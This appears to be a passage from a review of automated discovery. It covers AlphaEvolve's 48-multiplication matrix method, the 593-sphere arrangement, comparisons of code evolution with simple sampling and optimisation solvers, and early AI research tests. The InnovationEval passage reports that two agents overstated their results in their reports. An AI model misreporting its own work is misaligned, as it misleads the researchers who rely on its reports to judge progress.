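The number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices is roughly a constant times a power of n. The number of multiplications in the method determines the exponent, and the other operations affect the constant. For a 4×4 method with r multiplications and s other operations, the constant is 1 + s/(r − 16). The first rational version of the 48-multiplication method needed 315 other operations, so its constant was 1 + 315/32, or about 10.84. For a 2×2 method, the constant is 1 + s/(r − 4). The Strassen–Winograd method, an improved form of Strassen's, uses 7 multiplications and 15 additions, so its constant is 1 + 15/3 = 6.

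At a moderate size the 48-term version therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as Strassen–Winograd. It catches up very slowly. Each time n becomes four times larger, Strassen–Winograd needs 49 times as many multiplications and the new method 48 times as many, a relative gain of about 2%. It takes almost 29 such steps to make up a factor of 1.8, and 4 to the power 28.7 is about 2×10¹⁷. In symbols, the crossover is at

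n = (10.84/6)^(1/(log₂7 − log₄48)) ≈ 1.807^67.2 ≈ 2×10¹⁷.

A matrix with 2×10¹⁷ rows and columns would not fit into all the computer storage in the world.

Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) have since cut the constant to 7.375 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4×4×4⟩ algorithms into practice*. They searched equivalent forms of the method for one with many simple terms, then looked for sums that the program could compute once and reuse. These steps reduced the other operations from 315 to 204.

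Another way to save additions is to change the basis. The program rewrites both matrices once at the start, does all the recursive steps in the new form, and then converts the answer back. The conversions add relatively little work for large matrices, and each recursive step needs fewer additions. *On Why and How to Minimize the Arithmetic Complexity of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (Mårtensson and Stankovski Wagner, 2026) reports that Karstadt and Schwartz used this technique to reduce the additions in Strassen's method from 18 to 12, which gives a constant of 5. The best constant for 48 multiplications is now 5.667.

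| Comparison | Constant, 48 terms | Constant, Strassen type | Crossover size n | Storage for one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rational version against Strassen–Winograd | 10.84 | 6 | 2×10¹⁷ | 3×10³⁵ bytes |
| October 2026 version against Strassen–Winograd | 7.375 | 6 | 10⁶ | 9 terabytes |
| October 2026 version against the best 49-term version | 7.375 | 5.727 | 2.4×10⁷ | 5 petabytes |
| Both with a change of basis | 5.667 | 5 | 4,500 | 160 megabytes |

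The storage figures assume eight bytes per number. The third row is fairer than the second because it compares the new method with a 4×4 form of Strassen–Winograd whose additions have also been reduced, to 156. The last row is the most favourable to the 48-term method, and a matrix of that size fits easily on a laptop.

All four crossovers ignore the smaller terms in the operation count, and these matter most in the last row. Counting only the leading terms, the 48-term method is 1.9% ahead at n = 16,384, a size that suits repeated division by four. But its smaller terms add 2.9% to its operation count, according to the full formula that Dumas and colleagues give. The real crossover is therefore somewhat higher than 4,500.

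The new method is a bad choice for multiplying a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, because it takes 252 operations in all, compared with 205 for the best 49-multiplication method and 112 for the textbook method.

The calculation also leaves out hardware. Processors take time to move numbers in and out of memory, and chip makers have spent decades tuning the textbook method. Dumas and colleagues do not claim a measured speed-up and leave speed tests to future work. As of October 2026, the case for the method's practical use still rested on counting operations.

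### Rounding errors

A fast method that adds and subtracts entries many times can magnify rounding errors in computer arithmetic, which may make its answers too inaccurate to be useful.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 multiplications*, looked for the equivalent form of the 48-term method that magnifies errors least. Whether its error bound is better than that of Strassen's method depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices. With the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the bound grows as n^2.335 for the new form and n^2.772 for Strassen's. With the largest entry, Strassen's bound is slightly better, at n^3.585 against n^3.605. In tests on random matrices, the new form was almost always the most accurate of the fast methods they compared.

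The more accurate form requires extra additions. Its best leading constant is 9.19, or 5.75 with a change of basis. With the constant of 5.75, and counting leading terms alone, the method needs fewer operations than Strassen's only above about 12,000 rows, instead of 4,500.

### How much it matters in theory

Davis also doubted the method's theoretical interest, because mathematicians already knew methods with much lower exponents. The best at the time had an exponent of about 2.371, compared with 2.7925 for this one. But those methods have such large constants that they are faster only for astronomically large matrices, so researchers study small methods like Strassen's separately.

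In October 2026 OpenAI published matrix multiplication methods, found by an internal model, whose exponents come arbitrarily close to 9/4 (2.25). On 24 November it published a proof by such a model that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. If both results hold, the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the proof shows that faster matrix multiplication would allow an impossibly small circuit for checking lists for repeated items. The Lean version of the proof covers circuits that never divide by expressions containing matrix entries, which includes every sum of rank-one terms. For circuits that do, the result rests on the written proof alone, and OpenAI warns that its mathematical manuscripts still need checking. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed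 Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, which contradicts the Lean proof.

The exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices. It does not determine the smallest number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve's 48 was still the best known number in November 2026 for methods that work outside arithmetic modulo 2, according to the catalogue entry in the University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*. Epoch AI lists finding a 47-multiplication method for complex numbers as an open problem, which it rates "moderately interesting", and thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum.

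## What else did automated search find, and which of these results can outsiders check?

Outsiders could check AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method because Google DeepMind published all 48 terms. The company did the same for other mathematical objects the system found, such as arrangements of spheres. Outsiders have only Google's measurements of how much AlphaEvolve sped up the company's own data centres and model training.

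Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It reports that the system matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%, leaving about 5% where it fell short. Many of the known constructions are probably already optimal, so a match may be the best any search could do.

### 593 spheres

The most publicised of these records is an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The largest number that can fit is called the kissing number. It is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11.

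The scorer placed every centre at distance 2 from the middle. If the distance d between two centres was less than 2, it added a penalty of 2 − d. A total penalty of zero would mean a valid arrangement, but because of rounding, the search could often get only very close to zero. Georgiev and colleagues aimed for a total below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a separate mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

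A fact about triangles makes an exact check possible. Suppose each centre lies in the direction of a point with 11 whole-number coordinates. Any two of these points, x and y, form a triangle with the origin. If the side between x and y is at least as long as each of the other two sides, the angle at the origin is at least 60°. The two centres are both at distance 2 from the origin, so this angle puts them at least 2 apart and their spheres don't overlap. The checker only has to compare |x − y|² with |x|² and |y|² for every pair. These are all whole numbers, so there is no rounding.

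This check proves that 593 spheres fit, but it doesn't rule out 594. The best proven upper limit is 868, and Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use AlphaEvolve to lower it.

Davis, who stresses that he is not a mathematician, doubted that the extra sphere mattered much. It narrowed the gap between the record and the upper limit by 0.36%. The previous record came from Mikhail Ganzhinov's study of highly symmetric arrangements, which also set records in 10 and 14 dimensions. Davis considered Ganzhinov's approach more interesting and more likely to lead to further results.

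### What happened on the other problems?

Davis also complained in June 2025 that Google DeepMind had described only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record. The company said it had left out the others "to avoid clutter", but without the failures, a reader can't tell what kind of problem suits the system. Google DeepMind also had not reported how many hours people spent on each problem, how many settings they tried or how much computing they used.

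In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues published a study of 67 problems that extends the original list. It includes problems that the team tried only briefly and problems on which AlphaEvolve did worse than earlier work. A public repository contains code for some of the experiments. The study is less informative about effort. Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average, but readers can't tell from an average how much work went into the few that produced records. On one easy problem, a cheap language model beat the published record for a few dollars.

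Some of the records depended on human help. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, the differences within {0, 1, 4, 6} include every number from 1 to 6. The aim is to make the square of the set's size, divided by n, as small as possible, and this example scores 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers that reaches n = 6,166 and scores 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat that score alone, but it reached 2.6390 after the mathematicians supplied code for a known family of sets. Anyone can check such a set by listing its differences and looking for missing numbers.

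Another record depended on how long people kept trying. The problem is to find how close to flat the distribution of the sum of two random numbers can be when both are drawn independently from the same distribution. On a scale where 1 is perfectly flat, the record was 0.8892, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other researchers, Boyer and Li, then reached 0.9016 with a different method. After seeing this, Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours, and it reached 0.961 with a function made of 50,000 steps. A large improvement may therefore be easy to obtain on a problem that few people have attacked by computer. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, by contrast, the improvement was from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

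AlphaEvolve also had trouble finding general rules. One problem was to overlap thin triangles so that they covered as little area as possible. For a fixed number of triangles, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction within one or two hours. When the mathematicians asked for a rule that worked for any number, its programs did worse than the known construction on large numbers of triangles. The programs matched it only after the prompt suggested that construction as a starting point.

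Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### From a construction to a proof

The Kakeya construction gives a small set of grid points that contains a line in every direction. For the prime p = 5, the set has 53 of the grid's 125 points. A program can quickly confirm that it contains a line in each of the 31 directions, because each direction has only 25 parallel lines to check. But the claim covers infinitely many primes, so checking one set was not enough to verify it.

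The main part of the set consists of the points (x, y, z) for which y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z are both squares modulo p, where g is (p − 1)/4. Along a line on which x changes, each expression is a quadratic in x. For every such direction, completing the square gives a line on which both expressions are perfect squares at every point. Extra points with x = 0 contain lines in the remaining directions.

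Counting the points takes longer. Deep Think derived a formula for the number of points, and the mathematicians compared it with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5, the formula gives 125/4 + 175/8 − 1/8 = 53, which is correct. AlphaProof could then write the proof in Lean because the steps relied on facts already in Mathlib.

In four dimensions, Deep Think could give only an approximate formula, so the team could not test it against exact counts. The construction was also very close to one in a published paper that the mathematicians had not shown AlphaEvolve. As in three dimensions, the two constructions matched in their two largest terms.

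For the related Nikodym problem, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction that was hard to analyse with Deep Think. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and added ideas from probability, and the resulting construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

### Outsiders repeat the method

In June 2025 nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve, but programmers soon built open-source versions. For *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues used one of these versions, OpenEvolve, with models from Google and Anthropic.

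Bhan and colleagues tried to fill a grid with as many ones as possible, and zeros elsewhere, so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine places where they cross. For a grid with 11 rows and 22 columns, they found an arrangement with 121 ones. A checker has to test 165 choices of three rows with 1,540 choices of three columns, or 254,100 combinations. Other mathematicians had already proved that 122 ones are impossible, so 121 is the maximum. Bhan and colleagues settled two other grid sizes in the same way.

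They also gave lower bounds for 41 more sizes. These are weaker evidence of the method's power because, as far as they know, nobody had published values for those sizes, so there was no record to beat. The search reached the best value on only four of the seven sizes with known answers, so some of the 41 bounds are probably too low. Each size cost about $15 to $30, so this is one of the few results that outsiders can afford to rerun from start to finish.

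### Gains inside Google

Google DeepMind measured the following gains itself.

| Change | Reported gain | Google's test |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule for data centres | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Simulation, then measurements across all its data centres |
| Rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks | 23% faster kernels, 1% less Gemini training time | Runs on real chips, with half the matrix sizes kept out of the search |
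| Code for attention, a central operation in language models | 32% faster kernel, 15% faster steps before and after it | Random inputs, then review by experts |
| Arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | Fewer bits, no figure for the benefit | Review by chip designers |

The scheduling rule is the easiest for outsiders to assess, because Google DeepMind published it. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processor is idle, and the rule is meant to avoid this. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is −(c + m + m/c + c/m), and the scheduler gives priority to machines with higher scores.

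Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. A machine with 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free scores −5.8. The rule chooses the first machine, where the job would take an equal share of the free cores and free memory. Anyone can test the formula on other workloads, but how much it saves depends on Google's mix of jobs and on the rule it replaced.

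The 23% and 1% figures are consistent if the affected kernels take up about 5% of Gemini's training time, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot measure it. The circuit change probably mattered least, since Google DeepMind acknowledges that the software used later to turn the design into a chip layout independently found the same simplification.

### Do customers' results add evidence?

Google made AlphaEvolve generally available on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects reports from organisations with early access. The logistics company FM Logistic reports a 10.4% improvement in its warehouse routes. The payments company Klarna says it doubled the speed of a large training pipeline after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reports cutting the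 error in its demand forecasts by more than 5%.

These reports are some evidence that the method works outside Google. The customers had their own data and existing software to compare against, and the scorer runs on their own computers. But Google employees selected the reports for a product announcement, which includes no failures and no measurements by an independent tester. Some of the statements are also vague. For example, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer, calls the work "an encouraging first step" and gives no figure for any speed-up.

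A group at Old Dominion University says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality formula from the 1990s with no prior knowledge of the literature. The lack of prior knowledge is hard to establish, because the training data for the Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve may well have included descriptions of the formula.

None of these reports provides evidence about the 0.7% or 1% savings inside Google. But AlphaEvolve's general release lets customers test it on their own problems, which Davis could not do in 2025.

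### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Automated discovery does not require a language model. In October 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper in Nature on a reinforcement-learning rule that a computer had learned from experience.

People normally design the update rule, which determines how each experience changes a network's weights, but Oh and colleagues used a second neural network as the rule. Many players, each a neural network, used it to learn different games. The training algorithm then calculated how small changes to the rule would have affected the players' rewards, adjusted the rule accordingly, and repeated the process. This method calculates which direction of change should help, rather than trying a rewritten program and seeing how it scores, as code evolution does.

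The Nature paper reports that the learned rule beat all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also beat several leading methods on games that weren't used to discover it, which is stronger evidence that the rule is generally useful. Google DeepMind released code and a trained version of the rule, so other researchers can use it to train players and compare the scores. They can't read the rule as they can the scheduling formula, because it consists of a network's weights.

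### A spanning-tree algorithm without a scorer

By late 2026, language models were also finding algorithms by reasoning about them directly. One example involves the minimum spanning tree problem. Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 towns by cable and knows the cost of each of 5,000 possible links. It needs the cheapest set of 999 links that connects every town.

An algorithm has to read every cost, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links, m. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan matched this minimum on average with an algorithm that makes random choices. The best guaranteed running time known without randomness was Bernard Chazelle's, from 2000. It is proportional to m times a factor that grows with the network, but so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store.

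On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that removes this factor without using randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their account in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

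A scorer could hardly have guided a search to this result. If it timed programs on test networks, the factor that the new algorithm removes would be too small to notice among the other differences between programs. The improvement is in what one can prove about networks of every size, so it matters much more to theory than to people who build networks.

The new algorithm may also settle how fast an older one runs. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they proved to be as fast, up to a constant factor, as any non-random method that works by comparing costs, but they could not determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm works by comparing costs, as the classic form of the problem requires, then theirs also runs in linear time.

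Specialists can check the new proof for themselves, but they have to take the authors' word for how the ideas arose.

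## How much of an automated discovery is the model's own work?

A discovery made by code evolution depends on the language model, the procedure that chooses which programs the model sees, how people formulated the problem, and the number of attempts. Researchers study these contributions with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system and keep the rest the same.

Ablations show which changes matter most. On the mathematical problems in the AlphaEvolve paper, simple search procedures often did about as well as elaborate ones, while a better formulation or a useful hint could make a large difference. But ablations don't divide the credit into shares. If a result needs both a capable model and a good formulation, removing either one loses the whole result, so 100% of the credit could be assigned to each.

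### What Google removed from AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind ran ablations on two tasks, searching for matrix multiplication methods and for arrangements of touching spheres. In one version, the software gave the model the same starting program every time, so no program could build on an earlier one. In another, the prompt left out background information about the problem. The company tried three more versions on matrix multiplication. One used only a small language model, one let the model rewrite only the function that measures a candidate's error, and one kept the instructions in the prompt from evolving.

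Every reduced version of AlphaEvolve did worse than the full system, averaged over three runs, so the quality of the model, the information in the prompt and the chance to build on earlier programs all contributed. But Google DeepMind compared evolution only with no evolution, not with a much simpler way of building on earlier programs, and nobody outside Google could run AlphaEvolve at the time to test one.

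### Twenty dollars per problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) made that comparison with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system that Sakana AI released in 2025. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there, so they had no obvious reason to make ShinkaEvolve look bad.

Their simpler method, repeated sampling, sends the model the same prompt repeatedly, runs every program the model writes and keeps the best one. Their other method, sequential sampling, asks for 20 programs. It then picks three at random, regardless of score, from those that ran without errors and adds them, with their scores, to the prompt for the next 20. After ten rounds it starts over.

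Gideoni and colleagues tested three methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, allowing each method $20 of model use per problem. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same short prompt, which contained little mathematical advice.

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the distribution of a sum | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
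| Flatness of the distribution of a sum | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Even spacing of 16 points | Lower | 12.8893 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 | 12.8892 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
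| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Repeated sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems. These simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten hours for ShinkaEvolve, because they can test many programs at once.

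The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem to save money, so luck may have decided some of the close results. The $20 budget is also small, although ShinkaEvolve's developers spent only about $12 on their own circle-packing run. Gideoni and colleagues add that George Tsoukalas and others later spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on searching for proofs and still found that a very simple method was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

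The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, each method generated 50 programs per problem, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

Another experiment showed how easily luck can be mistaken for discovery. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design scaffolds to help a small model answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each scaffold attempted the 30 questions from 2024 three times, and each system kept its highest-scoring scaffold. With 50 or more candidates, the winner probably got lucky. On the 2025 questions, the accuracy of the chosen scaffolds fell by more than 10%. A human-designed method, which asks the model each question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat every chosen scaffold.

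### Hints

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles gives the record to beat and suggests putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. It also names software that can find the best radii once the centres are fixed. ShinkaEvolve reached its published score in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a short prompt.

Six runs are too few to measure the effect well. If the hints made no difference, chance would produce a result this favourable to them one time in five. But another test also suggests that this kind of help matters. When Gideoni and colleagues gave the model a ready-made function that calculates the best radii exactly, repeated sampling found the same packing as ShinkaEvolve within 1,000 programs.

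Advice that helps one system can hurt another. Adding ShinkaEvolve's hints lowered the score of repeated sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and of sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect the developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tended to make.

Useful information can also come from published research. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a code-evolution system that searches the literature for ideas. On a circle-packing task, the searches raised the system's best score from 2.735 to 2.981, and it needed four generations of programs instead of ten. Part of the credit for such a result belongs to the people who wrote the papers it used.

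### A better formulation

Gideoni and colleagues also changed the search space of one problem, the uncertainty inequality. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. The function must be symmetric around 0, and neither f nor f̂ may be positive at 0. A(f) is the distance from 0 beyond which f is never negative. A(f) and A(f̂) cannot both be small, and their product cannot fall below some constant. Nobody knows the constant exactly, but every function that meets these conditions gives an upper limit on it.

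AlphaEvolve used a formulation that mathematicians had published earlier:

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²)

Each H is a fixed polynomial in x, and each α is its coefficient. A function of this form is its own Fourier transform, so the limit is A(f)². Because f(0) must be 0, three of the coefficients determine the fourth, so the search covered only three numbers. The mathematicians had reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521.

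Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. On a budget of $20 each, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the limit by 0.0039, about 20 times as much as searching within the old formulation had.

A narrower search space had the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues allowed only functions with ten steps in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, all three methods stopped at 0.3824, worse than AlphaEvolve's 0.3809.

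People choose the search space in these systems. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and that they advised on how to formulate them. After an experiment on packing shapes, Georgiev and colleagues warn that AlphaEvolve may miss ideas that seem obvious to people.

### Where elaborate search did better

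Both simple methods reached only 438 on the 11-dimensional spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593. A well-known lattice, a regularly repeating arrangement of points, also gives 438, so the simple methods may have just reproduced it.

This gap shows that $20 of simple sampling can't replace AlphaEvolve on every problem, but it doesn't show why. ShinkaEvolve also evolves programs, but it did worst, with 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more mathematical guidance. Google DeepMind's own ablation is better evidence that evolution helps here, because AlphaEvolve did worse on sphere arrangements when its programs could not build on earlier ones.

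*EvoX* (2026) describes an open system that also changes its search strategy during a run. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven mathematical problems within 100 rounds. The paper notes that Google has not published how many rounds AlphaEvolve used, so nobody can compare the two systems on that measure. EvoX used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than AlphaEvolve's models, so better models may explain part of its success.

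*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) provides the best case for an elaborate procedure. The CodeEvolve system uses separately evolving populations of programs (islands), an archive of varied programs, and prompts that combine a program's ancestors with programs from elsewhere in the search. The researchers compared the full system with a basic form of evolution and with no evolution, running each version three times. When packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score of 2.93794. With 26 circles, basic evolution needed more than twice as many tests to match the full system.

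Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve under equal conditions, and CodeEvolve also found the best solution on six of nine problems. But they were testing their own system, and they did not compare it with sequential sampling. Some of the differences were tiny, such as CodeEvolve's best packing of 32 circles, which beat AlphaEvolve's by less than 0.06%.

The choice of model may explain why these results differ from those of Gideoni and colleagues. Assumpção and colleagues ran their detailed ablations with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, which may need more help from the search procedure than Gemini 2.5 Pro does. A weaker model can also make up for its lower ability with more attempts. On the 26-circle problem, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls to Qwen, which cost $6, or about 400 calls to Gemini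 models, which cost $35.

Evidence also conflicts on how to choose the programs in the prompt. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) reports that performance collapsed when the software showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs instead of the best ones. Showing the best programs but hiding their scores did much less harm, so the model seems to learn mainly from good examples. Yet sequential sampling also chooses programs at random and did well, possibly because it chooses only from the latest round, while the *DeltaEvolve* experiment chose from the whole history.

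*The Little Scientist* (2026) found little difference between procedures. In its controlled ablations, the best program from each version scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on benchmark data the search had not used.

### Solvers without a language model

Some of AlphaEvolve's problems can be solved without a language model, using a global optimisation solver. This is general-purpose software that takes variables, conditions and a quantity to maximise or minimise. It divides the possible answers into regions, calculates a limit on how good any answer in each region could be, and discards the regions that can't contain a better answer than the best found so far.

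To pack circles into a square, a user can give the solver the conditions that AlphaEvolve's scorer checks, and the solver searches for the positions and radii that maximize the sum of the radii.

In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) tried this on three families of problems. They used two unmodified solvers, the commercial FICO Xpress and the open-source SCIP. For 32 circles in a square, they raised the sum of the radii from AlphaEvolve's 2.93794 to 2.93957. Their result matches CodeEvolve's best score to five decimal places, so the two methods may have found the same packing.

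Another problem is to fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The solvers reduced the larger hexagon's side from AlphaEvolve's 3.9301 to 3.9249, and made smaller improvements on the 12-hexagon version and on two problems about spacing points evenly. The hexagon runs often took only minutes with the standard settings. AlphaEvolve's own checking code accepted all the solutions.

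People supplied the formulations, and the one for hexagons took some expertise. Hexagons can rotate, so the distance between their centres doesn't determine whether they overlap. For each pair, Berthold and colleagues added 12 variables, one for each side of the two hexagons, and equations that can hold only if the hexagons don't overlap. Eleven hexagons form 55 pairs, so this adds 660 variables.

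Some of the researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, and the team chose problems that are easy to state in a solver's terms. They did not try AlphaEvolve's best-known results, the matrix multiplication method and the 593 spheres. They describe solvers and language models as complementary, and credit the language models with drawing attention to classical problems that optimisation specialists had neglected for some time. According to the Zuse Institute Berlin, the team set its first records within weeks of Google's announcement.

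*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) explains that solvers, unlike scorers, can now often prove that an answer is the best possible, or at least put a limit on how much better another could be. Berthold and colleagues left these limits out for lack of space, so a later search could still beat their packings.

Language models often use conventional optimisation software themselves. Berthold and colleagues note that in one OpenEvolve run on packing 26 circles, the model eventually wrote a program that called SLSQP, a standard routine that improves a starting guess step by step while keeping within the problem's constraints. *EvoX* reports a similar program that refines a hexagonal starting layout with SLSQP. In such cases, the model chooses the starting layout and a suitable routine, and software that people wrote years earlier does the numerical work.

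### What the edits change

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines how searches reach their final scores. The researchers recorded every program from 121 runs of four open-source systems, using five language models and 16 tasks. One of them, Sebastian Pokutta, also took part in the solver comparison.

A language model sorted the edits into nine types. The most common type adjusted numbers in the program, such as step size. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it faster or called an outside software library were rarer, but each of these types was more likely to raise the score. The result for library calls is the least certain, because it rests on only 104 edits and because human reviewers often disagreed with the model's labels for this type.

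Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used standard software to tune their numbers without changing their structure. After the software tested only 24 settings per program, 13 of the 15 programs matched or beat the full run's best score. In one run on a problem about avoiding small triangles, the evolutionary run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program raised the score to 0.886. Software that needs far less compute could therefore have done a lot of the language model's later work, although it could not have made the earlier changes to the program's structure.

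In a typical search run, about 30% of the lines the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier from the same program's ancestors. Undoing a failed change is a normal part of searching, but the share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

To see how much luck contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each produced a run's new best score and sent each one to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score, so the prompt, including the earlier programs in it, accounted for much of the success.

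### When the model has to decide what to try

In all these experiments, people chose a narrow problem and wrote a scorer for it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI gave models more freedom. Agents had to invent a method for training AI models. Epoch AI compared the improvement from each agent's method with that from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique published by human researchers in January 2026 that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

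GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention.

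The agents could measure whether a training method worked, as in code evolution, but they had to think of the kind of method themselves. The test covers only one human invention, so the 15% figure may not apply to others.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original studies' authors rejected both of the agents' studies. These authors knew the questions well but may have favoured their own approach, and two studies are a small sample.

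These agents had a different task from GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm in November 2026. Computer scientists had stated the spanning-tree problem precisely decades earlier, whereas in an open-ended study the researcher also has to decide which experiments would answer the question.

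## What have language models contributed to physics?

Physicists have mostly used language models in conversation, without a scorer. The physicist poses a problem, the model reasons for minutes or hours, and the physicist checks the answer. In 2025 and 2026 the answers ranged from already published results to new formulas. All the cases below are theoretical, so the physicists checked them by calculation rather than experiment.

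### Rediscovering the symmetries of a black hole

In 2025 Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, derived hidden symmetries of an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. A symmetry is a transformation that turns every solution of the equation into another solution. The equation describes how a black hole responds to the steady pull of a nearby body, as the oceans respond to the Moon. Most objects deform a little under such a pull, but general relativity predicts that a black hole does not, and the symmetries help explain why.

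Lupsasca then gave the same equation to GPT-5 Pro, a test he describes in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's collection of case studies. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that the equation had only trivial symmetries. He opened a new conversation and first asked for the symmetries of the same kind of wave equation in flat, empty space. The model found them in about ten minutes. When he repeated the original question, it found the correct symmetries for the black hole in 18 minutes.

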